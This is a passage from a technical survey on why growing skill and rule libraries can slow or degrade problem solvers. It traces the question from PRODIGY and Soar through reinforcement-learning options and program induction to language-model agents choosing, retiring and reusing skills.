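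Such programs often became slower as they learned. Steven Minton's 1985 paper on keeping macro-operators selectively was an early demonstration of this, and by 1988 Minton had named the effect the *utility problem*. Chaudhry and Holder explain that macro-operators can save time in two ways. Applying one may take less time than applying its steps one by one, and it may also change the planner's path to the goal, which they call the re-ordering effect. But if the macro-operators fail to reach the goal, the planner falls back on the primitive steps and repeats part of the work it just did. When macro-operators share a step, the planner also has to check that step's preconditions again for each of them.

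PRODIGY, the planner that Minton worked on, learned *control rules*, which advise it to select, reject or prefer a particular goal or step. A control rule is not quite a skill, since it contains no procedure, but the accounting is the same. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, required the total benefit of applying such knowledge to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. PRODIGY turned this into a formula:

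utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average cost of matching

Suppose a rule saves 2 seconds whenever it applies, applies in one of every 20 tests, and takes 0.15 seconds to test. Its utility per test is 2 × 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.05 seconds, so the planner would be faster without it. This loss is hidden if you look only at the cases where the rule applied, because it saved time in all of them.

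PRODIGY first estimated a rule's utility from the single problem that had produced it, and later discarded rules whose measured matching time exceeded the time they saved. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) argued that this was too optimistic, because one problem is a poor guide to the full range and because rules interact. If two rules would each avoid the same ten-second dead end, together they still save only ten seconds, but the planner spends time matching both. Such errors could make PRODIGY ten times slower than before it learned any rules.

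The COMPOSER system tests new rules before adopting them. While the planner solves training problems, COMPOSER records where each candidate rule would have applied, without letting it influence the search. It then calculates the time the rule would have saved, minus the time spent matching it. It adopts a rule only when the evidence of a benefit reaches a chosen confidence level, which was 90% in the experiments. After each adoption, it discards the statistics for the remaining candidates, because the new rule changes how the planner works and may change their value.

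Gratch and DeJong compared several methods of deciding which rules to keep, all using the same rule generator. They tested them in three planning domains, with 100 training and 100 test problems in each, and repeated most of the runs eight times. After 100 training problems, COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in every domain. In one domain it adopted no rules, apparently because no available rule saved more time than it took to use, while the methods that did adopt rules there made the planner slower. A method with stricter statistical guarantees adopted no rules within the 100 training problems, but given far more examples, it beat COMPOSER in one domain.

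The comparison also showed that the form of a saved rule was not enough to predict whether it would help. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) had proposed that PRODIGY's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, in which no goal is explained by another goal of the same kind. Gratch and DeJong tested this by building a version that kept exactly the rules with this property, and it had the worst results in all three domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, including the one rule responsible for most of the slowdown in the domain where COMPOSER adopted no rules.

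#### Expensive rules in Soar

Using a single saved rule can take more computation than the work it replaces. This happened in Soar, a general problem-solving architecture whose rules fire when their conditions match facts in working memory. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, traced the extra computation to information that the learning procedure discards. For example, when Soar solves a route-finding problem, its control rules lead it down one promising path. The learning procedure leaves out these control rules to make the learned rule more general, so matching the new rule can require searching many paths that the original solution never visited.

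A learned rule can also lose the structure of the original solution, which may work out several parts separately and combine only the results. If the rule is a flat list of conditions, the matcher combines facts from different parts too early, and the number of partial matches multiplies. In 1996 Kim and Rosenbloom compared flat rules with rules that preserved the solution's structure. On route-finding tasks in a grid, Soar took 0.46 seconds per problem without learning, 1.42 seconds with flat rules, and 0.34 seconds with structured ones. At one condition of a flat rule, the matcher tracked 2,916 partial matches, while the structured rule never produced more than four. On a puzzle about placing numbered tiles in a square, the first flat rule produced over eight million partial matches and exhausted the memory. Structured rules cut the time per step from 4.51 seconds to 0.50.

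Individual rules that took a lot of computation to match were a bigger problem for Soar than the number of rules. Kim and Rosenbloom cite work by Robert Doorenbos in which a system learned more than a million rules, while the computation needed for matching grew more slowly than the number of rules. The matcher did this by sharing work between rules and ignoring irrelevant ones. Lookup in a very large library can therefore be efficient, but this doesn't reduce the number of sequences a search has to consider if many of the rules it finds are applicable.

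#### When more training makes the order worse

Chaudhry and Holder studied how the kind of task affects whether learned control rules reduce or increase the effort of solving problems. They built three artificial domains of 24 rules each and let a problem solver learn control rules from up to 16 training problems. In one domain, only one rule applied to each kind of goal, so advice about which rule to choose could only add effort, and the effort rose as training went on. In the domain where 18 of the 24 rules were the only ones for their kind of goal, learning also never brought the effort below its starting point. Learning did help in the domain where only 6 rules were the only ones for their kind of goal, but after a certain number of training problems the effort rose again.

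In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry kept every control rule and counted how often each had been useful. When several rules applied, the solver tried the one with the highest count first. The solver did the least work after four training problems in a small sentence-parsing domain and after three in a family-relations domain. In both, the work then increased with further training. These domains had only a few dozen rules at most, so the position of the minimum is weak evidence about larger systems.

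Their experiment with toy blocks isolates the effect of the order in which rules are tried. When every problem asked for a tower of two blocks, the solver learned what it needed from the first problem, and the work per problem stayed constant after that. The researchers then used a mixture of 18 problems with towers of two blocks, nine with three, and three with four. The work per problem fell and later rose, because the solver came to prefer rules suited to the taller towers, and these got in the way of the rules that worked for short ones. It kept all of its original rules and could fall back on them when the preferred ones failed, but it became slower on easy problems because experience with hard ones had changed what it tried first.

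### Skills that take several steps in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard way to give such an agent skills, called *options*. An option has three parts: a policy that chooses actions while the option runs, a condition that determines when it stops, and a set of situations in which the agent may start it. An option for opening a door, for example, reaches for the knob, turns it, stops when the door is open, and is available only where there is a door. An option can react to what happens while it runs, unlike a macro-operator, which is a fixed sequence of actions.

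Sutton and colleagues demonstrated options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time, and each move went in the wrong direction with probability 1/3. They added eight options, two per room, that took the agent to one of the room's exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options found the best route from every cell after two rounds of calculation. With single moves, two rounds covered only the cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, options alone could not reach it, but combining them with single moves still gave nearly correct values everywhere after four rounds. The agent also learned faster by trial and error with options, even on its first attempt.

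These options were well chosen, and each was available only in and next to its own room, so the agent never had all eight to consider at once. Sutton and colleagues note that options used indiscriminately can increase computation, and they refer to the utility problem by name. Adding options to the single moves changes how soon the agent reaches the best result it could eventually achieve, but cannot change that result.

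Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same rooms and showed how correct skills can slow learning. They gave the agent four options, each of which led to one of the doorways by the best possible route from anywhere in the building. The goal was inside a room, at least five steps from any doorway. Until the agent first finds the goal, it has no reason to prefer any action, so it chooses at random, and every option it chooses takes it back to a doorway. If the four options and the four single moves are equally likely, half of the probability is on skills, as in the earlier calculation. The chance of five single moves in a row is then only 1/32, and most such sequences do not lead to the goal.

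The agent with all the options from the start learned more slowly than the agent with none. Under either of two restrictions, the agent with options learned faster. In one version, it received the options only after 20 attempts, when it already had a rough idea of where the reward was. In the other, it had them from the start but could not use them in the room with the goal. The second restriction is more instructive because it changes only where the options apply, not the options themselves. But it requires knowing which room contains the goal, which a learning agent would usually have to find out.

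To test whether the options worked mainly by directing random exploration, Jong and colleagues removed most of the randomness. They made the agents assume that every untried action was excellent, so the agents tried everything systematically. Agents with options then learned no faster than agents without them, even when given a ready-made option that led straight to the goal.

Jong and colleagues also questioned some earlier evidence that options help. Systems that discover options commonly learn them by replaying stored experience, which gives the agent extra practice on old data. When they gave an agent the replay without creating any options, it improved just as much. If an agent with skills outperforms one without, the benefit may therefore come from the processing that produced the skills rather than the skills themselves.

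#### A general condition

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, derived conditions under which skills pay. They consider environments without chance, where the only reward is for reaching a goal, and separate the difficulty of finding solutions from the difficulty of learning from experience already gathered. For exploration, they use the average of −log q, where q is the probability that random actions reach the goal. If there is one solution of d steps and |A| equally likely actions, this is essentially d × log |A|, the logarithm of the blind search. For learning from experience, the difficulty is

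|A| × (average length of the shortest solution)

because the agent has to cover all the actions, and knowledge of the reward spreads back from the goal one step at a time.

In the example with 10 primitives, the learning difficulty is 10 × 8 = 80 without skills and 11 × 5 = 55 with one useful skill. For a task that cannot use the skill, it is 11 × 8 = 88. Both the penalty for a useless skill and the reward for a useful one are therefore mild, and the task that benefits breaks even at 6 skills (16 × 5 = 80) instead of between 29 and 30. This fits Li and colleagues' more general finding that skills are better suited to improving exploration than to improving learning from experience.

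Whether any skills can help depends on how compressible the solutions are. Li and colleagues define a measure of incompressibility that is high when the shortest solutions look like random sequences of actions. For environments such as the Rubik's cube, where no sequence of moves solves two different positions, the measure runs from 0 to 1. They prove that above a threshold, which is about 0.95 with 10 primitive actions, every possible set of macro-operators makes learning from experience harder. They also construct environments in which macro-operators always make exploration harder.

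The experiments covered 31 sets of macro-operators in each of four small environments, including a sliding puzzle and a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. For all four learning algorithms tested, the best set brought a larger improvement in environments where solutions were more compressible. Four environments are few for a correlation, but the result agrees with the theory. Compression is still a sensible guide to where skills are likely to help, even though it does not penalize each additional choice enough.

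### Forgetting in program induction

If a large skill library gives a system too many choices, the system can try to remove some. This idea has received the most attention in inductive logic programming, a form of program synthesis whose programs are sets of logical rules. Its counterpart to a skill library is called background knowledge. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) describes a system that solves the easiest tasks first, adds each solution to its background knowledge, and uses those solutions to solve harder tasks. This system did substantially better than one that treated every task separately. But it saved everything it learned, and a large amount of irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse.

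Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, calls this "catastrophic remembering", the inverse of the better-known tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. For the kind of learner he studied, the number of possible programs is at most

(m × p^(j+1))^n

where p is the number of named relations that a program may use, m is the number of rule templates, j is the largest number of conditions in a template, and n is the number of rules in the program. If the system forgets half of the relations, the count shrinks by a factor of 2^((j+1)n). With two conditions per rule and four rules, that is 2^12 = 4,096. The difficulty is to forget only what future tasks will not need, and Cropper proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case.

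Cropper's system, Forgetgol, takes old programs off the list that new programs may call but does not delete them, so anything that already depends on them continues to work. He tested two ways to decide which programs to remove from the list. *Syntactic forgetting* expands every program into its basic parts and drops duplicates. *Statistical forgetting* estimates how likely a program is to be useful again and compares the expected amount of searching with and without it, much as PRODIGY did for its rules.

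In one experiment, the system learned to build Lego structures from up to 20,000 tasks. The version that remembered everything became clearly worse after 12,000 tasks, and at 20,000 it solved only about 80% of them. With syntactic forgetting, the system solved all of them and learned three times as fast. In a second experiment, in which a robot moves a ball around a grid, remembering everything lowered performance by less than one percentage point, although syntactic forgetting still doubled the learning speed. The robot could nearly always reuse an earlier program, so it rarely needed a new one with more than two rules, and a search that shallow is manageable even with many remembered programs to try.

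Statistical forgetting did no better than remembering everything, because it hardly ever removed anything. Cropper attributes this to the formula, in which the length of the target program dominates the expected cost. The successful method can remove only exact duplicates, so it would forget nothing if every program were different. The experiments counted a task as solved once the system found a program for it, and did not measure the programs' accuracy on new examples.

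### Where the comparison with language-model agents holds

None of these experiments used language models, so we can only infer what carries over to today's agents. The closest parallel is the shift in probability. An agent that has read the "deploy to staging" page can still restart the server first, but it seldom will. Small shifts can also compound over a long task, though probably not by the full factor of 256. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but an agent that has departed from a written procedure once may well keep departing from it.

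PRODIGY's formula also applies with tokens (the units in which models read and write text) in place of seconds. Suppose a skill's description adds 100 tokens to the prompt for every task, and the skill saves 10,000 tokens in one task out of 200. The average saving is 50 tokens per task, less than the 100 the description adds, so the skill increases token use overall. As with PRODIGY's rules, a developer who examined only the tasks that used the skill would conclude the opposite.

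The exponential growth in search caused by a larger library does not carry over to language models in the same form. A language model proposes an action directly from the task and the rest of its prompt instead of enumerating programs, so a fifty-first skill does not multiply the number of candidates it has to reject. Voyager puts five programs into the prompt whether the library holds ten or a thousand. A larger library instead makes retrieval harder, which can leave the agent with a wrong or missing skill rather than a longer search. The problem that Jong and colleagues found is also less likely in its pure form, because a language model seldom starts by choosing at random. Their remedy is still relevant, since a written skill's conditions for use serve the same purpose as the set of situations in which an option is available.

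Synthesizers and agents differ most in how well they can recover from a bad first choice. A synthesizer tests each candidate against the examples and moves on if it fails, so poor ordering mostly just slows it down, except where several programs pass the same test, as with X and Y. An agent often carries out its first choice in a real environment. If the library leads it to run the database script before checking who owns the database, trying another approach afterwards does not undo the change.

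## Choosing the right skill as the library grows

A language-model agent rarely reads its whole library before a task, because the full texts would fill the prompt. It chooses skills from short summaries, or a separate program chooses for it. The term q in the formula for the effective policy represents this choice.

### From a short description to the full text

With SKILL.md skills, the prompt includes every skill's name and description, however large the library is. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how much text this adds. They used tasks from SkillsBench, which provides expert-written skills for each task, and added irrelevant skills from a public skill market. A run used about 485,000 input tokens with only the needed skills installed and 1.95 million with 1,000 irrelevant ones added.

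An agent with a large library can search it before reading any skills. Embedding search, the method Voyager uses, returns the skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 34,198 public skills. With the task text as the only query, the top five results contained 47.0% of the needed skills. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own queries, inspected the results and searched again, it found 63.1%. It found 26.6% with keyword search alone, and 65.5% with keyword and embedding search over both descriptions and full texts.

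A second model can then rerank the candidates by reading them more closely. *SkillRouter* (2026) does this for a pool of about 80,000 skills, and its reranker can read each skill's full text, which the agent does not see at first. According to *SkillFusion* (2026), SkillRouter's first choice was correct 31 to 44 percentage points more often with access to the full text. The descriptions evidently omit much of what distinguishes one skill from another.

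The agent still has to open the skill. Liu, Ji and colleagues ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each under increasingly realistic conditions. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert-written skills, with an order to open all of them | 55.4 |
| The same skills, opened at the agent's discretion | 51.2 |
| The same skills among distractors | 43.5 |
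| Five search results from a pool that includes the expert-written skills | 40.1 |
| Five search results from a pool without them | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

Claude opened all of the expert-written skills in just 49% of runs when no other skills were installed, and in 31% when distractors were added.

A search at the start of a task can also miss skills that the agent turns out to need later. In an example from *The Router Within* (2026), a user asks an agent to find out why an overnight benchmark run missed its target. The agent fetches the report and learns that the program under test gets no reward until it has collected a hidden key and reached a locked exit. The agent now needs the skill on exploration strategies, which nothing in the request suggested.

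### Near-duplicates, vague descriptions and false matches

*Skill++* (2026) gives a simple example of a near-duplicate, in which a library contains a skill for writing AI papers and somebody adds one for biology papers with the same name and description. The model that chooses skills then picks the biology skill for an AI paper. In the main experiment, a library grew from 27 to 731 skills, and each of 198 programming requests needed three to five of them. Of the 115 requests that the model handled correctly when their skills first became available, 62 failed by the end, although neither the old skills nor the model had changed. In some cases the model chose a new skill instead of the right one, and in others new skills filled the five available places and left no room for it. These two errors made up 87.5% of the failures.

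A vague description can do the same to many skills at once. In *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases "black-hole skills", which are so general that they capture requests from unrelated areas. The "deploy" skill from the first section moved in this direction when its description grew to include repairs.

A skill can also look relevant without helping. *More Skills, Worse Agents* (Song and Wei, 2026) describes a task, "mario-coin-counting", whose wording is closer to the description of a skill for extracting video frames than to that of the skill that helps. The agent chose the frame-extraction skill in all 26 runs. Weaker models may be more prone to this mistake. When Liu, Ji and colleagues removed the expert-written skills from the pool, Kimi K2.5 solved 19.8% of tasks with retrieved skills and 21.8% with no skills, while Qwen3.5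 solved 19.7% and 20.5%, respectively. The differences are small, but the retrieved skills did not help either model.

### Selection accuracy and library size

Xiaoxiao Li (who did not write the survey by Li cited earlier) fitted a curve to the decline. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o a list of 5 to 200 artificial skills and a request that exactly one of them fitted. The models had to answer with the name of that skill. Their accuracy roughly followed

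accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72. For GPT-4o they were 83.5 and 1.56. In both cases α was between about 0.96 and 0.98.

Taking α as 0.97, the curve for GPT-4o-mini with 50 skills gives

(50/91.8)^1.72 ≈ 0.352

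accuracy ≈ 0.97 / 1.352 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives an accuracy of 88% for 25 skills, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. Li calls this a phase transition, in which accuracy stays high until the library reaches a critical size and then drops sharply. The fitted curve is more gradual. It falls fastest at about 42 skills, where accuracy is already down to 77%.

Accuracy probably fell mainly because more of the skills were similar, not because the library was larger. Li's 200 skills came from 40 categories of five, so a random library of 50 contains on average one close relative of any given skill, while the full set contains four. A separate experiment supports this explanation. Both models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills, but their accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the 20 skills formed ten similar pairs, such as one skill that adds numbers and one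 that averages them. When each of ten skills had two similar alternatives, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Li therefore recommends specific descriptions, such as "compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data".

Chen, Yu and colleagues studied 15 newer models and 1,141 real skills, with more than three million decisions in total. They found a logarithmic decline,

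accuracy = a − b log N

in which every doubling of the library costs the same number of points. This looks different from Li's curve, but the two are hard to tell apart over the middle of the range. On Li's curve, going from 50 to 100 skills costs 27 points and going from 100 to 200 costs 25. Both formulas explain over 97% of the variation in their own data.

Errors also accumulate when a task needs several skills. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that the chance of choosing all of them correctly in advance is roughly the product of the separate chances. If each choice has a 90% chance of being correct, four choices will all be correct about 66% of the time. Carrying out one step correctly before choosing the next skill can improve difficult later choices about fourfold. When the researchers used these laws to optimize libraries, accuracy on held-out requests rose from 71.3% to 91.7%.

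Neither formula should be extended far beyond the libraries it was based on. For 1,000 skills, Li's curve predicts an accuracy below 2%. But when Liu, Chen and Zhang asked three newer models to pick up to five skills from lists with 1,000 irrelevant ones, the models found 82.5%, 80.7% and 58.4% of the skills they needed. This test was easier because the models had five picks instead of one, and the irrelevant skills were a random sample rather than close matches for the needed ones. Even so, a gap this large suggests that κ describes two models from 2024 and one artificial collection rather than a general limit.

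### Why agents stop opening skills

The same three models did much worse when they had to choose skills while working on the task. With no irrelevant skills installed, they opened 73.6% of the needed skills, but with 1,000 installed they opened 27.4%. They rarely opened a wrong skill, but the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

To find the cause, Liu, Chen and Zhang took ten of the tasks and replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The agents then opened 63.9% of the needed skills, up from 18.6%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Telling the agents to consider skills before starting instead raised the figure only to 44.6%. The researchers suggest that during a task each description works like a conditional instruction ("open this skill when..."), and a thousand of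 these compete with the task. This fits the results, but the researchers did not examine what happens inside the models.

These results differ from those of *Skill++*, where most failures came from competing skills, mostly because the set-ups were different. In *Skill++*, the model had to choose five skills for every request, and the researchers deliberately added similar skills. In the other experiment, the agent could open none. Song and Wei found both kinds of error when they tested two Claude models with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. The pass rate was 21 points lower with the largest library than with a library of only helpful skills. The share of runs that used no skill rose from 12% to 38.5%, and the share that used at least one unhelpful skill rose from zero to about 9%.

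Song and Wei also split the loss into two parts, matching the two terms of the effective policy. About 14 of the 21 points came from changes in which skills the agent used (the term q). The other 7 came from worse results after the same kind of selection, perhaps because the prompt was longer, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

An agent's success rate can stay nearly level even as it gets worse at selecting skills. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the needed skills when the library had no distractors and 30.9% when it had 1,000. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in three runs fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, because it could often solve them without the skills.

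A practical remedy is to choose a handful of skills before the task begins and show the agent only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, letting a language model make this choice raised the share of tasks the three open models solved at least once from 38.6% to 51.6%, and cut total token use by almost three quarters. With 10,000 skills, the full list was too long for a model to choose from directly. The best method was to have a model write several search queries and choose from the combined results. Agents solved 50.4% of tasks this way, compared with 41.5% using embedding search alone. The weakness of choosing in advance, as in the hidden-key example, is that the agent may need a skill that was not selected.

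### The Library Drift study

Better search leaves the library's contents unchanged. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the library small and useful by removing skills based on their results. They use "library drift" to mean that an agent's accumulated skills make it perform worse than it would with none. The term is narrower than behavioral drift, which covers every change in the effective policy.

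The researchers started with 378 short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP+ and discarded those that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs. They sampled 100 of the remaining problems, 60 for learning and 40 for testing. The model had one attempt at each problem and could not run its code. The system, called Ratchet, went through 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times.

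In each round, keyword and embedding search produced a shortlist of written skills for each problem, and a language model picked one or none. After a failure, another call to the model judged whether the skill had helped, hurt, made no difference or not applied, and labeled the type of error. When at least three failures shared a label, the system wrote a new skill for them, following an authoring guide that kept the skills similar in form.

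Every attempt went into an evidence log, to which the system could only add. From this log it calculated a contribution score for each skill:

score = (successes − failures) / trials

The system retired a skill once it had at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. For example, a skill with 44 successes and 56 failures scores −0.12, which meets both conditions. At most 50 skills could be active, and if a new one would exceed this cap, the system removed the skill with the lowest score.

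The share of test problems solved rose from 0.258 with no skills to an average of 0.584 over the last ten rounds. Eight variants each changed one part of the system. The gain in the table is the average over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

| Version | Gain | Test problems given a skill (%) | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 | 73 | 50 |
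| Skills written but never shown to the model | +0.002 | 0 | 42 |
| Top search result always used | +0.077 | 98 | 42 |
| No authoring guide | +0.187 | 80 | 50 |
| Retirement after 20 trials, at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 | 19 | 2 |
| No merging of similar error labels | +0.374 | 80 | 50 |
| No check for errors that a skill already covers | +0.363 | 70 | 50 |
| Cap of 100 | +0.317 | 75 | 100 |
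| Authoring guide rewritten every ten rounds | +0.372 | 74 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the model's freedom to reject search results mattered more than the authoring guide, which they call the most valuable component. The system's gain fell by 0.251 when it had to use the top search result every time, and by 0.141 without the guide. Neither safeguard against duplicates helped, perhaps because the guide already made new skills consistent. Doubling the cap hardly changed the average gain but made the three runs vary more, with gains between 0.172 and 0.440.

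The evidence for retirement and the cap is weaker than the paper suggests, because no variant removed either of them. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a library grows without limit, which is the problem in its title. A mathematical guarantee in the paper is too weak to show this, because it only rules out performance more than 0.35 below the level without skills. That level was 0.258, so an agent that solved nothing would still meet the guarantee.

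### Why early retirement did harm

The variant that retired skills after 20 trials ended up with two skills and no gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to chance. They put a score's margin of error at about 0.44 after 20 trials and 0.20 after 100. If the model solves 60% of problems with a skill, the variant has about a 24% chance of retiring that skill after its first 20 trials, for having ten or fewer successes. The original rule has about a 0.2% chance of retiring it after its first 100 trials, for having 45 or fewer. Under either rule, the skill could still be retired later, since the system keeps checking.

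The score also ignores how hard the problems are, and more trials would not fix this. The model solved about 26% of the test problems without skills. On such problems, a skill that makes no difference scores 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48. A skill that raises the success rate to 45% is very useful, but it scores −0.10 and qualifies for retirement even under the original rule. The stricter variant required a success rate above 50%, so it probably discarded many good skills that had not been unlucky in their trials. A better score would compare results on similar problems with and without the skill, as COMPOSER did when it estimated what a rule would save before adopting it.

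The variant's final loss of 0.019 is less than one problem out of 40. Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that the two surviving skills did harm, and the result was slightly negative in all three runs. But the lost gain was far larger, about 13 problems out of 40.

The evidence log was more informative than the success rate while this was happening. By round 30 the library had shrunk to two skills, but performance declined only gradually because the model mostly worked without skills. Keeping such records took more computation. The full system made 43% more model calls than the version that never showed its skills to the model, and ran for 6.5 hours instead of 2.3.

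### Rare but important skills

Retirement by results works best for skills that the agent uses often. Each round in Ratchet had 100 attempts. If 50 skills were active and 73% of attempts used one, an average skill would need nearly 70 rounds to collect 100 trials. A skill that an office agent uses once a month would need more than eight years. The cap is a greater danger to such a skill, because Zhang and colleagues mention no minimum number of trials before the cap can remove it. A skill that failed the only time the agent used it has the lowest possible score, −1.

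Counting successes also leaves out how much each one is worth. Suppose one task in 400 needs a skill for restoring a database from backup, and the skill saves 20 hours of work each time. Suppose also that the skill's description distracts the agent in one task out of 200, which then fails and takes ten minutes to repeat. The skill causes two failures for every task it rescues, so a count of successes would rate it as harmful. But it saves an average of three minutes per task and wastes only three seconds. PRODIGY would keep the skill because its utility formula includes the size of the saving.

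Removing skills by date of last use has the same problem. According to the documentation of *meta-router* (2026), an independent add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the agent drops the least recently used skills from the list it shows the model once there are more than roughly 30 to 50, though the files stay on disk. A backup procedure is rarely used, so it is likely to be among the first skills dropped.

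Keeping every skill on the visible list is not a good answer either, because irrelevant descriptions strongly suppress the use of other skills. But a skill can leave the list and remain searchable, much as Forgetgol kept old programs without offering them to new ones. This protects a rare skill only if the search finds it when it is needed, so its description should state precisely when it applies. Even then, a procedure that nobody has run for a year may no longer work. *SkillOps* (2026) checks skills for compatibility, risk and validation as well as usefulness, which gives a developer grounds for keeping or repairing a skill with few recorded uses. A developer may have to remove an unsafe skill however often it succeeds.

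Clearer descriptions can also reduce the need to delete skills. When a new skill arrives, *Skill++* rewrites the skill's name and description to state what it covers, how it differs from the most similar older skill, and which related tasks it excludes. *Skill++* removed no skills from the library of 731, and the model chose every required skill for 76.3% of requests, versus 36.4% with the original descriptions.

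Another option is to merge related skills. The strongest libraries in *SkillFlow* usually consisted of one or a few skills that the agent revised repeatedly, rather than many narrow ones. However, merging or revising a skill can remove a rarely used instruction, just as retiring the skill can. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill with a detailed method for calculating bonuses across income tiers. A later edit fixed a real failure elsewhere but weakened that calculation, even though the skill was still in the library.

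## Whether agents reuse the skills they write, and whether the skills help

An agent may ignore a retrieved skill, and a skill that helped once may never be useful again. Papers on skill libraries often report only that an agent solved more tasks after it got the library. This result doesn't show whether the agent used the skills, whether it used any of them twice, or whether they caused the improvement.

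### Three ways to measure it

*Direct reuse* means that the agent calls or copies the same skill in a later task. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counts it by searching finished solutions for a skill's exact text or, more loosely, for its name. The first use doesn't count, so a skill that appears in three solutions has two reuses.

*Soft reuse* means that the agent imitates a skill as an example and changes parts of it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, measures this as the smallest share of a skill's words that one would have to delete or replace for the rest to appear, in order, in the solution. The share is 0% for an exact copy and 25% if only 15 words of a 20-word skill appear in the solution in the same order.

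*Causal benefit* is the difference the skills make when the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without them, using the same amount of computation. A task is a gain if the agent solves it only with the skills, and a regression if it solves it only without them. The change in the success rate is then

(gains − regressions) / number of tasks

With 12 gains and 8 regressions in 100 tasks, the success rate rises by only 4 points, although the outcome changed in 20 tasks.

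A higher score after adding a library doesn't establish any of the three, because running a library takes computation that could have gone into more attempts. Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability 0.2 per attempt, and a checker recognizes correct solutions. A library raises the probability to 0.3, but maintaining it takes as much computation as two extra attempts. With the same total computation, the agent could make three attempts without the library and succeed with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. The library would still look helpful in a comparison that gave each version one attempt.

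### Rare reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE

LEGO-Prover converts written mathematical proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Its skills are lemmas, small proved results that may help with larger proofs. One part of the system writes proofs and requests lemmas, while another tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones to make them more useful.

The system learned over 20,000 lemmas in its original evaluation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the published logs of its successful final attempts and found that only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, had reached the part of the system that writes proofs. Just one of these appeared word for word in two solutions. When they matched lemmas by name instead of exact text, they found six that were reused, none in more than two solutions.

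The lemmas might still have helped as examples, so the researchers gave each problem its own library so that no lemma could pass between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. They suggested that the benefit came from self-correction, since the system keeps retrying lemmas that Isabelle has rejected. Twelve problems are a weak test, however, because they offer few chances for a lemma from one problem to help with another.

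TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. For each question, it generates five programs without its library, five that create a new helper function, and five that import a stored one. It then chooses the most common answer (self-consistency). When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions, its final libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

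They then removed the import step but kept the total at 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two of them. In number theory, for example, accuracy went from 25.8% to 29.0%. They credited TroVE's original advantage to self-consistency and to the variety of its prompts.

The 2025 study repeated the LEGO-Prover analysis with newer models and distinguished using a lemma in one proof from reusing it across problems. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name, so the model could use the lemmas it was given. But no lemma appeared word for word in proofs of two different problems. Only one lemma's name did, in a faulty step that the software later replaced. The pattern was the same for soft reuse. Retrieved lemmas resembled individual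 proofs more closely than other stored lemmas did, but they were no more likely to resemble proofs of two problems.

The researchers also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library. Based on the cost of model calls, each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

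| Model and share of the test set | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

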